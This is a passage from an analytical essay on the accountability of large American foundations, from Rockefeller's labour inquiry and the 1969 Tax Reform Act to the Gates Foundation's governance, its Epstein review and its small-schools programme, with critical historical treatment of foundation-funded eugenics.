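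Abrahamson and colleagues write that the public feared a new attempt to suppress unions, and that Rockefeller Jr. had no such aim. West thought Rockefeller Jr. wanted a substitute for unions that would placate the public and leave employers in control. The letters are not enough to establish what he intended, but they show a serious conflict of interest, because the foundation's chosen expert on labour was advising its president on how to end a strike at the family's company. Today's self-dealing rule, which did not exist in 1914, might cover such an arrangement.

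### The Walsh Commission

Congress created the Commission on Industrial Relations in 1912 to find the causes of labour unrest. Its chairman, Frank Walsh, questioned Rockefeller Jr. for hours in May 1915. Rockefeller Jr. admitted that he could choose and remove the company's directors, according to newspaper reports in History Matters' *In the Hot Seat*. But he had not read the testimony from the coroner's inquest into the Ludlow deaths, because he had trusted the company's officials to tell him what happened. Two commissioners complained that Walsh was too hostile, but he had made the president of the largest American foundation explain himself under oath, which no voter or grant recipient could have done.

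The Commission on Industrial Relations had no power to correct the foundations, and its members disagreed so badly that they filed several separate reports. In the main staff report, published in the commission's final report (1915), research director Basil Manly found that the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations had at least $250 million between them. Their yearly income of $13.5 million was at least twice what the federal government spent on education and social service. Manly also noted that most of the Rockefeller trustees were salaried employees of Rockefeller or his foundations, whom Rockefeller could dismiss at any moment.

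Manly would have liked to recommend abolishing large general-purpose foundations, but he couldn't define them in a way that spared other charities. Instead he proposed requiring a federal charter for every nonprofit corporation with more than one function and over $1 million. The charter would cap the corporation's size, list its permitted activities, open its books to inspection and stop it from hoarding income. To enter a new field, a foundation would need its board's unanimous approval, and would have to notify Congress and wait six months. Manly also wanted the government to spend more on education and social service, as a counterweight to the foundations.

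Parts of the report express anger but do little to prove harm. Manly argued that the foundations' money belonged by right to the American people because it came from low wages and high prices. He also claimed, without giving figures, that private efforts to help Belgian war refugees had almost completely stopped after the Rockefeller Foundation announced it would help them, and he blamed the foundation for this. His evidence on the labour inquiry was much stronger, because it came from Rockefeller Jr.'s own correspondence.

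Congress did not adopt the charter plan and imposed no comparable set of rules on foundations until 1969, but it did stop one programme. Since 1906 the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity for schools, had been helping the Department of Agriculture teach southern farmers better methods. The board spent $925,750 on this work under an agreement that was not quite secret but had never been published. When members of Congress discovered the agreement in 1914, some accused the Rockefellers of undue influence. Congress then paid for a national system of farm education itself and barred the board from taking part. This resembles the handover Reich describes in his defence of foundations, except that legislators took over the programme partly because they distrusted its donor.

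The coal company adopted an employee representation plan in 1915, with King's advice. Miners elected representatives to meet the managers, but the company still did not recognise their union. West called the plan a "hypocritical pretense". *Representation and Rebellion* (Rees, 2010) reports that the plan lasted until 1942 and that employers around the world copied it. Congress outlawed company-run unions in 1935.

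The foundation's trustees ended the labour programme and concentrated on public health and medical education, where they expected less controversy. But Rockefeller money returned to social questions within a few years. In 1918 Rockefeller set up the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a separate charity named after his late wife, with nearly $74 million. It paid for a large part of the growth of American social science, and the foundation absorbed it in 1929. The retreat had applied to only one legal entity in a group that shared trustees and a family office, and that entity's board continued to choose its own members.

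### Medical schools and the doctors they stopped training

Carnegie's money had already begun to change medicine, the field to which the trustees retreated. Most American medical schools at the time were businesses with no research facilities. The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching sent Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training, to inspect all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. The Flexner Report of 1910 concluded that the United States needed only 31.

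Medical schools were already closing before Flexner wrote his report. The United States had 162 in 1906 and 131 in 1910, as state licensing boards and the American Medical Association raised their standards. The number fell to 95 by 1915 and 81 by 1922. The report probably sped up the closures, but nobody can say by how much, because schools that failed to meet the new licensing rules would have struggled anyway.

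Foundations had more influence over the schools that survived. Flexner joined the General Education Board, which had given about $91 million to medicine by 1936, as the sociologist Paul Starr recounts in *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982). Seven institutions received more than two-thirds of it. The board wanted professors of clinical subjects to give up private patients and live on a salary. Johns Hopkins agreed in 1913, in return for $1.5 million. Harvard, which could afford to do without the board's money, refused the condition.

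Poorer institutions had less choice. The Carnegie Foundation also paid professors' pensions, but not at colleges under church control. Manly found that several colleges had given up their religious affiliations to get Carnegie money. Colleges could refuse the free pensions, but those that did risked losing staff to colleges that accepted them.

Black medical schools were the least able to resist. Flexner thought only two of the seven that existed in 1910, Howard and Meharry, were worth keeping. He assumed that Black doctors would treat only Black patients and wanted them to concentrate on hygiene. The other five schools had closed by 1923, and most white schools refused to admit Black students.

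Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools*, estimated the loss by projecting the closed schools' graduation figures forward to 2019. They used two assumptions about growth, based on the record of Black medical schools that stayed open. The five schools would have trained about 28,000 more doctors under steady growth and about 35,000 under rapid growth. In 2019, there would have been 29% more Black medical graduates.

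These projections assume that all five schools would have found the money to meet modern standards and then expanded for a century. Some were so small and poor that they might have closed whatever Flexner wrote. The estimate also leaves out any benefit to patients from having fewer badly trained doctors. But even if the true figure is a quarter of the lower estimate, it is about 7,000 doctors. A foundation with $91 million to spend on medicine could have improved more of these schools. The General Education Board later gave large sums to Meharry, so its trustees evidently did not think the task was hopeless.

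### Hookworm and the Rosenwald schools

Two other programmes of the period have a better record, and economists have measured their effects. Rockefeller gave $1 million in 1909 to fight hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anaemia and tiredness. His Sanitary Commission surveyed eleven southern states and found that about 40% of school-age children were infected. It worked with state and county officials to treat people at travelling clinics and teach them to build better latrines. The campaign also left behind a system of county public health offices, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*.

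In *Disease and Development* (2007), the economist Hoyt Bleakley compared places where hookworm was common before the campaign with places where it was rare. If treatment helped, children in the worst-affected places should have gained most, and adults, who had fewer infections, much less. He found this pattern in census data on school enrolment, attendance and literacy. He also followed the children into adulthood and estimated that childhood infection lowered wages by about 43%. At that rate, eliminating hookworm in an area where 40% of children had it would raise average wages by about 17%.

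The economist David Roodman repeated Bleakley's analysis in 2018 with larger census samples. He found that the worst-affected areas had been catching up for decades before the campaign and continued to do so long afterwards, and he could not find a clear break in the trend when treatment arrived. The campaign certainly cured many people of an unpleasant disease at a low cost, but the large effect on wages that Bleakley reported is much less certain.

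Julius Rosenwald, head of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, worked with the Black educator Booker T. Washington to build schools for Black children in the rural South. Between 1914 and 1931 the programme helped build nearly 5,000 schools, enough for about 36% of the region's rural Black school-age children. Rosenwald paid about 15% of the cost, Black residents raised slightly more, and local taxpayers covered most of the rest.

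In *The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement* (2011), Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder used census data and Second World War army records to compare Black children who had a Rosenwald school nearby with those born too early, or in the wrong county, to attend one. They also used white children and urban Black children, who were not eligible, as comparison groups, because communities that raised money for a school may already have cared more about education. Rural Black children with full access to the schools completed about one more year of education than those with none, and literacy and test scores also rose. The gain in schooling was large enough to explain close to 40% of the narrowing in the education gap between Black and white southerners born between 1910 and 1925.

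The comparison groups make this evidence stronger than Bleakley's. Rosenwald's programme also fits Reich's model, because counties owned the schools and paid to run them. Black parents had some influence, since a school depended partly on money they raised. But they also paid taxes to white officials who spent much less on their children than on white children, and the programme worked within segregation. Rosenwald distrusted perpetual trusts, so he required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, 16 years after he died.

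### Molecular biology, new crops and eugenics

Foundations also created whole fields of research. Their influence lasted longest in these fields, and the people affected were often far from those making the decisions.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from the early 1930s, decided that biology lagged behind physics and chemistry and would benefit from their methods. He paid for work such as Linus Pauling's on the structure of proteins and Dorothy Hodgkin's use of X-rays to study molecules. In 1938 he named the field molecular biology. Weaver and his staff found promising scientists by visiting laboratories and asking leading researchers whom they admired. Scientists outside that network had little chance of a grant and nobody to appeal to. But other scientists could test the results, and after the Second World War federal research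 money far exceeded the foundation's, so a mistake by Weaver would not have shaped the field for long.

The foundation's agricultural programme affected many more people. It began in Mexico in 1943, where its plant breeders, including Norman Borlaug, developed high-yielding, disease-resistant wheat. The foundation later worked with the Ford Foundation to set up research institutes in several countries, including one in the Philippines that bred new kinds of rice. Journalists and officials called the resulting rise in harvests the Green Revolution.

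Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender estimated the effects of the Green Revolution in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), using differences in when improved varieties of each crop arrived and how well they suited each country. They found that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have reduced income per person in developing countries by 17% in 2010. Few charitable projects have had a comparable effect, even allowing for the public money that helped to spread the seeds.

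Carl Sauer, a geographer at the University of California, warned the Rockefeller Foundation in 1941 that American plant breeders might destroy Mexico's native crops by pushing commercial varieties. The foundation was free to go ahead with its programme despite his objection, and it did. The Mexican government could have refused the programme, and farmers could decline the seeds. But poor farmers without irrigation, whom the new wheat suited badly, had no say over which crops the foundation's scientists chose to improve. The foundation's broad charter also allowed its priorities to move far from the work on disease that had made it famous. By the early 1970s, none of its programmes had "health" in its title, and the trustees responded by adding the word to the name of the population programme.

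Rockefeller and Carnegie money also funded eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research institute that Carnegie founded, took over the Eugenics Record Office in New York in 1918. The office collected family histories to show that poverty, crime and "feeblemindedness" were inherited. Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, wrote a model law for compulsory sterilisation, which Virginia followed closely in 1924. He also gave evidence for the state in the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman he had never met. The Supreme Court upheld her sterilisation in 1927. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

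The Rockefeller Foundation supported German research institutes in the same field, including the psychiatric institute of Ernst Rüdin, who later co-wrote the official commentary on the Nazi sterilisation law. Eugenic ideas also appeared in the foundation's mainstream science. A 1934 report on Weaver's biology programme included the question of whether genetics might one day allow people to breed "superior men".

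The people most affected had the least power to object. Many of those sterilised were poor, confined to institutions or legally unable to refuse, and Buck lost her case in court. Scientists could object, and some did, including the biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who attacked Laughlin's immigration statistics in the 1920s. In 1935 the Carnegie Institution finally asked outside scientists to review the office's records, and they judged them useless for studying human heredity. The institution closed the office at the end of 1939, after running it for 21 years, but the sterilisation laws stayed in force for decades.

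Congressional oversight would have been little help. The Carnegie Institution already had a federal charter of the kind Rockefeller had failed to get. But the House committee on immigration had appointed Laughlin as its eugenics expert, and Congress passed the restrictive Immigration Act of 1924 after hearing his evidence.

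## The Ford Foundation, its donor's heirs and the law of 1969

Henry Ford set up his foundation mainly to keep the Ford Motor Company in the family, whereas Rockefeller and Carnegie set up theirs to give money away. By the mid-1930s Congress had raised the tax on the largest estates to 70%, and Ford feared that his heirs would have to sell so many shares to pay it that they would lose control of the company.

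According to *Control Stock* (Abrahamson 2020), Henry Ford's attorney organised the Ford Foundation in 1936 and drafted wills in which Ford and his son Edsel left it 95% of the company's stock. The family kept the remaining 5%, which carried all the voting rights. Stock left to a charity was exempt from estate tax, so the heirs saved an estimated $321 million while continuing to run the company.

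Ford thought that charity encouraged dependence and that foundations tended to benefit insiders, and he gave his foundation no specific mission. Its charter lists "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", which covers almost anything a charity can legally do. Until Ford died in 1947, the foundation gave away only about $1 million a year, and no law required it to give more. Hundreds of other business owners copied him. In 1960 Business Week said the real motive behind most foundations was "keeping control of wealth (even while the wealth itself is given away)".

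### The sale of the Ford shares

The two bequests made the foundation the richest in the world, with about four times the assets of the Rockefeller Foundation, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. But its wealth was nearly all in one company, and it had no vote on who ran that company. Time's *Ford Stock for Sale* reported that the foundation held 3,089,908 nonvoting shares. The family controlled the company with 172,645 voting shares.

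The trustees wanted to sell some of the stock to spread the risk. The New York Stock Exchange would not list non-voting shares, and selling voting shares would end the family's sole control. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported a deal, announced in late 1955, that would give investors 60% of the votes and let the family keep 40% for as long as it held enough of its special shares. The government ruled that the foundation would owe no capital gains tax on the sale.

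The family gave up sole control and in return received an extra 1.74% of the company, worth nearly $60 million on paper, according to Financial History (2017). Most of that must have come from the foundation's stake, because the foundation owned most of the stock. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, ran the company and chaired the foundation, so he had an interest in every side of the bargain. The price may have been fair, since the foundation got shares it could sell. But the self-dealing ban that Congress passed in 1969 would probably have prohibited the exchange at any price.

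The foundation began selling its Ford shares in January 1956 and had sold them all by 1974. This counts against Posner's view that nobody corrects a foundation's mistakes, because the trustees began fixing an expensive weakness more than a decade before Congress made other foundations do the same.

### Henry Ford II's resignation

Henry Ford II deliberately signed away his family's control of the foundation in 1948. He told a congressional committee in 1952 that with so much money it would "hardly be right for one family" to decide how to spend it. *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018), published by the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors foundations, adds that he and his brother Benson kept two votes on a board of 16. Henry Ford II also appointed the committee, led by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, that wrote the foundation's programme,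 which covered world peace, democracy, the economy, education and the study of human behaviour.

Henry Ford II later regretted enlarging the board. One reason was a dispute over the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, a favourite cause of his grandfather's, which was short of money after the city's 1967 riots. Benson asked the foundation for help three times and got nothing. McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, told Henry II that hospitals were not part of its programme. The foundation finally gave $100 million in 1973, and Bundy made clear there would be no more.

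Henry II complained years later that getting the grant had been like pulling teeth. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit* quotes another trustee, who thought it should have been difficult and asked, "Did any other hospital get that much money?" The question is reasonable, because an independent board is supposed to be able to turn down the founder's relatives.

In December 1976 Henry II resigned as a trustee, and the New York Times put his letter on its front page the following month. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and wrote that it was hard to see any recognition of this in its work. He also thought the staff were turning inward and ignoring outside ideas. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* points out that the letter also praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement".

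The letter seems to have affected other donors more than the foundation. John Olin, a conservative who manufactured chemicals and munitions, reasoned that if the Ford Foundation could drift from its founders' intentions with a Ford still on the board, his own foundation certainly could after his death. He told his trustees to spend everything within their working lives, and the John M. Olin Foundation made its last grants in 2005. The Ford Foundation gave groups in Detroit only $698,000 that year.

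### Whether this was mission drift

People use the term "mission drift" for three different things. Trustees can break a clear instruction, for example by funding an opera house with money the donor left for a hospital. They can interpret a vague instruction in a way the donor would have disliked. Or they can adapt to new conditions, as the American polio charity now called the March of Dimes did when it turned to birth defects after a vaccine had largely eliminated polio. An attorney general can enforce a clear instruction but has little basis for acting if the donor never wrote one.

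Fleishman (2018) argues in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* that the Ford Foundation could not have departed from its donor's intent because he never expressed any. Capital Research Center replies that Henry Ford's wishes were plain from his own giving. He gave away $37.6 million in his lifetime, about a third of his income, and the largest shares went to a hospital and to two museums in Dearborn, near Detroit.

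Fleishman is right that the trustees broke no instruction. But a donor's habits are some evidence of what he wanted, and the trustees gave Ford's very little weight. Still, his habits are a poor guide to spending billions of dollars, and his stated opinions are a worse one, since he disapproved of foundations. The trustees reinterpreted a vague charter with Henry II's help. The foundation's civil rights work in the 1960s was also partly an adaptation to events nobody had foreseen in 1936.

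Henry Ford II had a famous name and 33 years on the board, but once he had lost the votes, he could only criticize the foundation publicly and resign. Much later, the foundation chose to renew its ties to Detroit. It contributed $125 million to the deal that ended the city's 2013 bankruptcy, and in 2019 its board elected Henry II's grandson, Henry Ford III, as a member.

### Three grants that angered Congress

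Bundy took over the foundation in 1966 after serving as national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. That year he announced that equality for Black Americans was the country's most urgent domestic problem. The foundation's grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5% of its domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

In 1967 New York City let three neighbourhoods try running their own schools through local boards, and Ford helped pay for the planning. One was Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black and Puerto Rican part of Brooklyn. Its board tried to remove 19 teachers and administrators in May 1968, and the teachers' union responded with strikes that closed most of the city's schools for weeks that autumn. State legislators abolished the experimental districts the next year.

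Bundy had also chaired the mayor's panel that recommended dividing the whole school system into community districts. Reich's defence of foundations depends on officials judging an experiment independently before they adopt it. But Bundy was president of the foundation paying for the trial, and he was advising the mayor to expand it before anyone knew whether it worked.

In 1967 the foundation gave $475,000 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group. Part of the money paid for a voter registration drive in Black neighbourhoods. The New York Times said the drive might help Carl Stokes, a Black candidate for mayor. Stokes won that November by 1,851 votes, according to Capital Research Center, and became one of the first Black mayors of a large American city.

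The margin was so small that the drive could have decided the election, although nobody can show that it did. Foundation staff had hoped to steer CORE towards what an internal paper called "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action". Most of Ford's money for civil rights organisations went to the much more moderate National Urban League. Still, the foundation's critics in Congress thought its tax-exempt money had helped to elect a mayor.

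The third controversy involved the least money. After Senator Robert Kennedy's assassination in 1968, the foundation gave eight of his former aides just over $130,000 in total for travel and study. Fellowships were normal grants, but these looked like a favour to one political camp, and Bundy had served under the senator's brother, President John F. Kennedy.

### Patman, the Treasury and Bundy's testimony

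Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had been investigating foundations since 1961. He formed a subcommittee with himself as the only member and produced more than 5,000 pages of reports, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. Unlike earlier congressional critics, he focused more on foundations' money than on their politics. He found families who used foundations purely for private benefit, and he argued that ordinary taxpayers had to make up the lost revenue. He also blamed foundations for a fall in the stock market in 1962, which hurt his credibility.

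The Treasury checked Patman's claims with its own survey of about 1,300 foundations and reported to Congress in 1965. Troyer (2000), one of the Treasury's drafters, recalls in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* that Patman was so unpopular in Congress that the drafters confined their main mention of his work to one footnote in tiny type.

The Treasury rejected Patman's view that foundations had too much economic power, and found serious abuses at only a minority of them. But the foundations it surveyed had 213 holdings of 20% or more of a company's stock, and about half of these had paid them nothing that year. Among holdings of at least half of a company, more than 70% had paid nothing. The shares had not generally risen enough in value to make up for this, so donors had taken tax deductions for gifts that were producing very little for charity.

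Congress did not act until 1969, after the Treasury disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no federal income tax in 1967. The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, put foundations first on its list for hearings. Many witnesses from the foundations denied that anything was seriously wrong. John D. Rockefeller 3rd testified that his gifts to charity had been large enough to eliminate his tax bill, but that he voluntarily paid some tax. He meant this as a defence, but committee members wondered why a rich man should be able to choose whether to pay tax.

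Bundy did worse. Troyer describes him as much cleverer than most people and not very good at hiding that he knew it. By the end of his day of testimony, some members were openly annoyed. Bundy later said he had been tired, and that the most important thing with congressmen was to be "good humored".

Troyer rejects the popular account of the law as Congress's revenge on Bundy. He helped produce the Treasury report, so he is not a neutral source, but the dates support him. The House had passed limits on self-dealing and hoarded income in 1950, when Bundy had no role at any foundation. His testimony and Ford's grants explain the restrictions on what foundations may fund, but not the financial rules.

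### What the Tax Reform Act changed

President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969. Most of its rules for foundations can be matched with a particular complaint.

| Complaint | Response in the 1969 Act |
|---|---|
| Families used foundations to keep control of companies | A 20% limit on the combined holdings of a foundation and its insiders, with up to 35 years for existing foundations to sell |
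| Insiders did business with their own foundations | A general ban, replacing a rule that allowed deals on fair terms |
| Foundations accumulated money and gave little | A yearly payout of all income or 6% of investment assets, whichever was larger |
| Ford's awards to Kennedy's aides | Travel and study grants to individuals only under procedures that the IRS has approved in advance |
| The Cleveland voter drive | Money for voter registration only through non-partisan groups active in at least five states and over more than one election |
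| Careless handling of money in Ocean Hill-Brownsville | A duty to monitor how recipients other than public charities spend their grants |
| Attempts by Ford's grantees to change how New York ran its schools | A penalty tax on lobbying |
| A candidate who handed out his foundation's cheques at churches while campaigning | A ban on spending to influence a particular election |
| Weak supervision by the IRS | A 4% tax on investment income, partly to pay for audits |

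The tax did not do its job. The revenue went into the general budget, and Congress never reserved it in practice for supervising foundations.

Several harsher proposals failed. The House had wanted a tax of 7.5%. Patman had long called for a 25-year limit on foundations' lives, and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, father of the later vice president, took up the idea. The Senate Finance Committee agreed to a weaker version that would have ended a foundation's tax exemption after 40 years. Even senators who were angry with foundations did not want to tax them out of existence, and the full Senate rejected the committee's version by 69 votes to 15.

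Congress also ignored a Treasury proposal that would have limited donors and their associates to a quarter of the board's seats once a foundation was 25 years old. The Treasury, like the Walsh Commission's staff half a century earlier, had seen that a donor's friends make poor supervisors. Losing this proposal hurt accountability more than losing the lifespan limit, because the proposal would have put outsiders in a position to correct a foundation's judgement, which no rule in the Act does.

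### What happened to payout and self-dealing

Before 1969, some foundations gave away little of their income. The Houston Endowment, a large Texas foundation, paid out 14.4% of its income in 1968. The 1969 law made that illegal. Congress later reduced the minimum payout to 5% of assets, and in 1981 it dropped the requirement to pay out all income. An IRS study found that charitable distributions fell at first after the 1981 change but rose in the long run. The later rise is weak evidence for the looser rule, because foundations' investments also grew substantially in those years.

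Flannery (2023) found from tax returns that the median payout stayed just above 5% every year from 2015 to 2021. According to Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026), the MacArthur Foundation made news by raising its rate, paying out 7.1% in 2025, because few large foundations had done anything similar.

The clustering suggests that many boards treat the legal minimum as a target. The 1968 figures are hard to explain if boards would have chosen about 5% without a law, even though that is roughly what a foundation can spend each year and still last forever. The rule most likely raised giving by the foundations that gave least and gave the others a respectable reason to stop at 5%.

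The evidence on self-dealing is fairly good for the law's first two decades. The IRS audited foundations intensively in the 1970s and less intensively in the 1980s, and Troyer reports that it consistently found high compliance. He credits the law, and a flat ban is certainly easier to enforce than a test of fairness. But the IRS now examines so few returns that nobody can be confident compliance is still as high.

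The limit on business holdings had the most visible effect. Many foundations sold quickly, although they had decades to comply. The Kresge and Ford foundations swapped blocks of stock in their founders' companies. A commission of foundation supporters had estimated that 40% of gifts to foundations had come as controlling stakes in companies, and people in the field feared that few donors would create foundations without such stakes. The number of new foundations did fall in the 1970s, but it recovered in the late 1980s and then soared. Abrahamson thinks the main cause of the recovery was the growth of the largest fortunes. He adds that founders had less need by then to put controlling stakes in foundations, because estate taxes had eased and a family could control a listed company with a fifth of its shares or less.

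Less expectedly, the restrictions on grants led Ford to concentrate on lawsuits, which the new law did not restrict. Its staff had also concluded by 1970 that trying to moderate groups like CORE brought trouble for little gain. By 1976 the foundation had spent nearly $31 million on public interest law, including early support for the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Mexican American Legal Defense and Education Fund. These organisations have probably shaped American policy more than one voter drive in Cleveland could have. An internal evaluation in 1976 argued that test cases produced more change per dollar than housing projects did. Henry II objected to Ford's support for public interest law firms, among other things.

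### The 2025 tax proposal and federal pressure

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have raised the tax on foundations' investment income according to their size. The rate would have stayed at 1.39% for foundations with less than $50 million in assets and risen to 2.78% from $50 million, 5% from $250 million and 10% from $5 billion. Ford and Walker put the Ford Foundation's endowment at $16 billion in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended...*, so the foundation would have paid the top rate.

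A $10 billion foundation that earned $500 million in a year would have owed $50 million in tax, up from $6.95 million. Because foundations subtract this tax from their required payout, the minimum it had to distribute would have fallen from $485.55 million to $442.5 million. If it gave only the minimum, the Treasury's extra $43.05 million would have come entirely from money for charities. The tax would have made large foundations smaller, but it would not have given anyone more power to correct them.

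The Senate removed the increase, and President Trump signed the law without it in July 2025. *A Bipartisan Plan to Raise the Foundation Payout Rate*, an opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, instead proposes raising the minimum payout to 6% or 7% and limiting how much of a foundation's own expenses could count toward it, so that the extra money would go to charities. The article estimates the gain from a 6% rate at almost $11 billion a year and predicts that the foundations' trade associations will oppose the plan.

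The executive branch has also put pressure on foundations. In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to list possible targets for investigations into diversity programmes, and named foundations with at least $500 million in assets as one kind of target. That September he told the Justice Department, the Treasury and the IRS to look into the funding of political violence, including by tax-exempt organisations. The New York Times reported the same month that a senior Justice Department official had asked federal prosecutors to plan investigations of the Open Society Foundations, which the investor George Soros founded. The organisation denied any wrongdoing.

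In 1969, foundations could answer their critics at public hearings, and they persuaded the Senate to reject the 40-year limit. A foundation under investigation has no such forum and may drop controversial grants long before a prosecutor has to prove anything in court.

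## The Gates Foundation in American schools and world health

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has kept control of the foundation that he and Melinda French Gates, then his wife, set up in 2000, whereas Henry Ford II gave up his family's control of the Ford Foundation and came to regret it. The Gates Foundation had $76.9 billion in assets in 2023, according to The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years*. Its budget for 2026 is a record $9 billion, more than twice a 5% payout on those assets. About 70% of the money goes to global health and the rest to American education and to farming in poorer countries, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gates Foundation sets $9 billion annual budget before 2045 closure*.

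### Who controls the foundation

From 2006 to 2021 the foundation's three trustees were Gates, French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett, who had promised it a gift of shares every year. Buffett left in 2021, the year the couple announced their divorce, and they became the only trustees.

In January 2022 they added four people to the board: the telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa; the economist Minouche Shafik; Thomas Tierney, who co-founded a consulting firm for charities; and Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive. Devex doubted that the newcomers would bring very different points of view. French Gates left in 2024. The other current members are Helene Gayle, Ashish Dhawan and Sri Mulyani Indrawati, a former Indonesian finance minister who joined in January 2026 (Gates Foundation, 2026). Shafik is on leave to advise the British prime minister.

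Gates and his chief executive hold only two of the eight seats, so the foundation would just about meet the limit on donors and their associates that the Treasury proposed in the 1960s. But the Gates Foundation's *Board Governing Principles* make the number of seats much less important than it looks:

- The board can act only by a majority that includes the chair, who is Gates.
- Gates appoints the independent members, for terms of up to three years.
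- The board has no say over the separate trust that holds the endowment.
- Gates, as trustee of the foundation, can rewrite or repeal the rules.

The other members could refuse Gates a majority for a budget or a new chief executive. Gates could then change the rules or wait for their terms to end. Their real power is to argue with Gates and, if that fails, to resign in public.

In May 2025 Gates announced that the foundation would spend everything and close on 31 December 2045. In *My new deadline*, he explains that its first charter had put the closure several decades after the founders' deaths. He expects the foundation to spend more than $200 billion by 2045, or about $10 billion a year. A closing date prevents the sort of long drift that upset the Fords, but it doesn't make the foundation easier to correct in the meantime. Gates, who will be 90 in 2045, could be in charge until the end.

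### The Epstein review and Buffett's exit

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier, pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. From 2011 to 2014 he had roughly 30 meetings with ten of the foundation's leaders and staff, including Gates, according to WilmerHale (2026), the law firm the foundation hired to review the relationship. Many of the meetings concerned a donor-advised fund that would pool gifts from rich people for global health. Staff repeatedly warned about Epstein's conviction, and their warnings reached Gates. The foundation dropped the idea only after a breakfast in December 2014, at which it became clear that Epstein had misrepresented his guests' willingness to give.

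WilmerHale found no evidence that the foundation paid Epstein or knew about his continuing crimes. It did not see Gates's personal communications, though, and it did not examine the endowment trust or Gates's private office. The foundation released a three-page summary and did not say whether it would publish the full report, according to Pollard (2026), in *Bill Gates called meeting Epstein a ‘grave error in judgment.’*

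The staff had seen the risk but could not stop the chair. Under new rules, the chief executive will screen risky projects that Gates or other leaders introduce, and can take them to the full board. This is an improvement, but the chief executive will have to restrain the chair of the board that sets the executive's pay.

Buffett had more leverage than anyone on the foundation's staff. He had given it about $48 billion. His 2025 gift alone, $4.6 billion, equals about half of its 2026 budget. In July 2026, a week before the review came out, he gave it nothing and said his remaining shares would go to his family's foundations. He had been waiting for the review's findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But Buffett told CNBC that his children's readiness to give away his fortune mattered more than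 Gates's "distasteful" association with Epstein (Funk, 2026, *Warren Buffett on Bill Gates’ ‘distasteful’ friendship with Jeffrey Epstein*).

Whatever his reasons, Buffett was one of only three trustees during all 30 meetings, and he said in March 2026 that there had been "a lot I didn't know". The foundation responded to the loss of his money by pointing to Gates's $200 billion commitment, which lets it continue as planned.

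### Small high schools

The foundation spent about $2 billion on American high schools between 2000 and 2008. Much of the money went to creating schools small enough for teachers to know every student, by opening new ones or dividing large ones.

Part of the case for small schools rested on a statistical error. Supporters had noticed that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling, in *Evidence That Smaller Schools Do Not Improve Student Achievement* (2006), pointed out that this was also true among the worst. A school's average score depends partly on luck in who enrols, and this chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of students. The average for a school with 25 students in a grade will therefore vary about four times as much as the average for a school with 400. Among the Pennsylvania schools that Wainer and Zwerling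 studied, the smallest 3% made up 12% of the 50 highest scorers and 18% of the 50 lowest.

Some of the early results were bad. Denver used foundation money to split Manual High School into three schools in 2001. They shared a building, lost students and cut courses. The district closed them in 2006, and more than 500 teenagers had to find another school. Gates wrote in his January 2009 annual letter that many of the small schools had not raised achievement "in any significant way". By then the foundation had turned its attention to teachers.

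The best evidence on small schools came out in 2010. New York City had closed more than 20 large, failing high schools and opened over 100 small ones that took students of all abilities, partly with the foundation's money. Students rank the schools they want, and when a school has more equally eligible applicants than places, a computer picks among them at random. MDRC, a research organisation, compared the students who won these lotteries with those who lost. The two groups should have been otherwise alike, including in how much their parents cared about education, so this was a much fairer test than comparing large schools with small ones.

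MDRC's first report covered 105 schools and found that winning a place raised the chance of graduating in four years by about 7 percentage points. Rebecca Unterman's *Headed to College* (2014) followed more students for longer and found a gain of 9.4 points, from 62.2% to 71.6%. It also found that college enrolment rose by about 8 points. A companion study found that the small schools cost around 15% less per graduate, because fewer students needed a fifth year.

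The foundation stopped backing small schools before it learned that one of its largest investments in them had worked. New York's small schools were mostly new, with staff chosen for the purpose, whereas a divided school often kept its old staff and habits, so the lottery results do not show that dividing a school would help. They suggest that the foundation had treated two quite different programmes as one, which a more patient funder might have discovered.

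The closures could have harmed students who never got into a small school, if the remaining large schools had to take more of those who struggled most. James Kemple's *High School Closures in New York City* (2015) examined this risk and found that students at the closing schools did no worse than they would have otherwise. Later students, who had to enroll elsewhere, graduated at a rate about 15 percentage points higher.

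### Rating and rewarding teachers

The foundation next argued that schools should rate each teacher using students' test gains and classroom observations, then pay the best teachers more, train the weaker ones and dismiss those who did not improve. It funded a study of about 3,000 teachers that randomly assigned classes to some of them and found that the ratings predicted how much students would learn.

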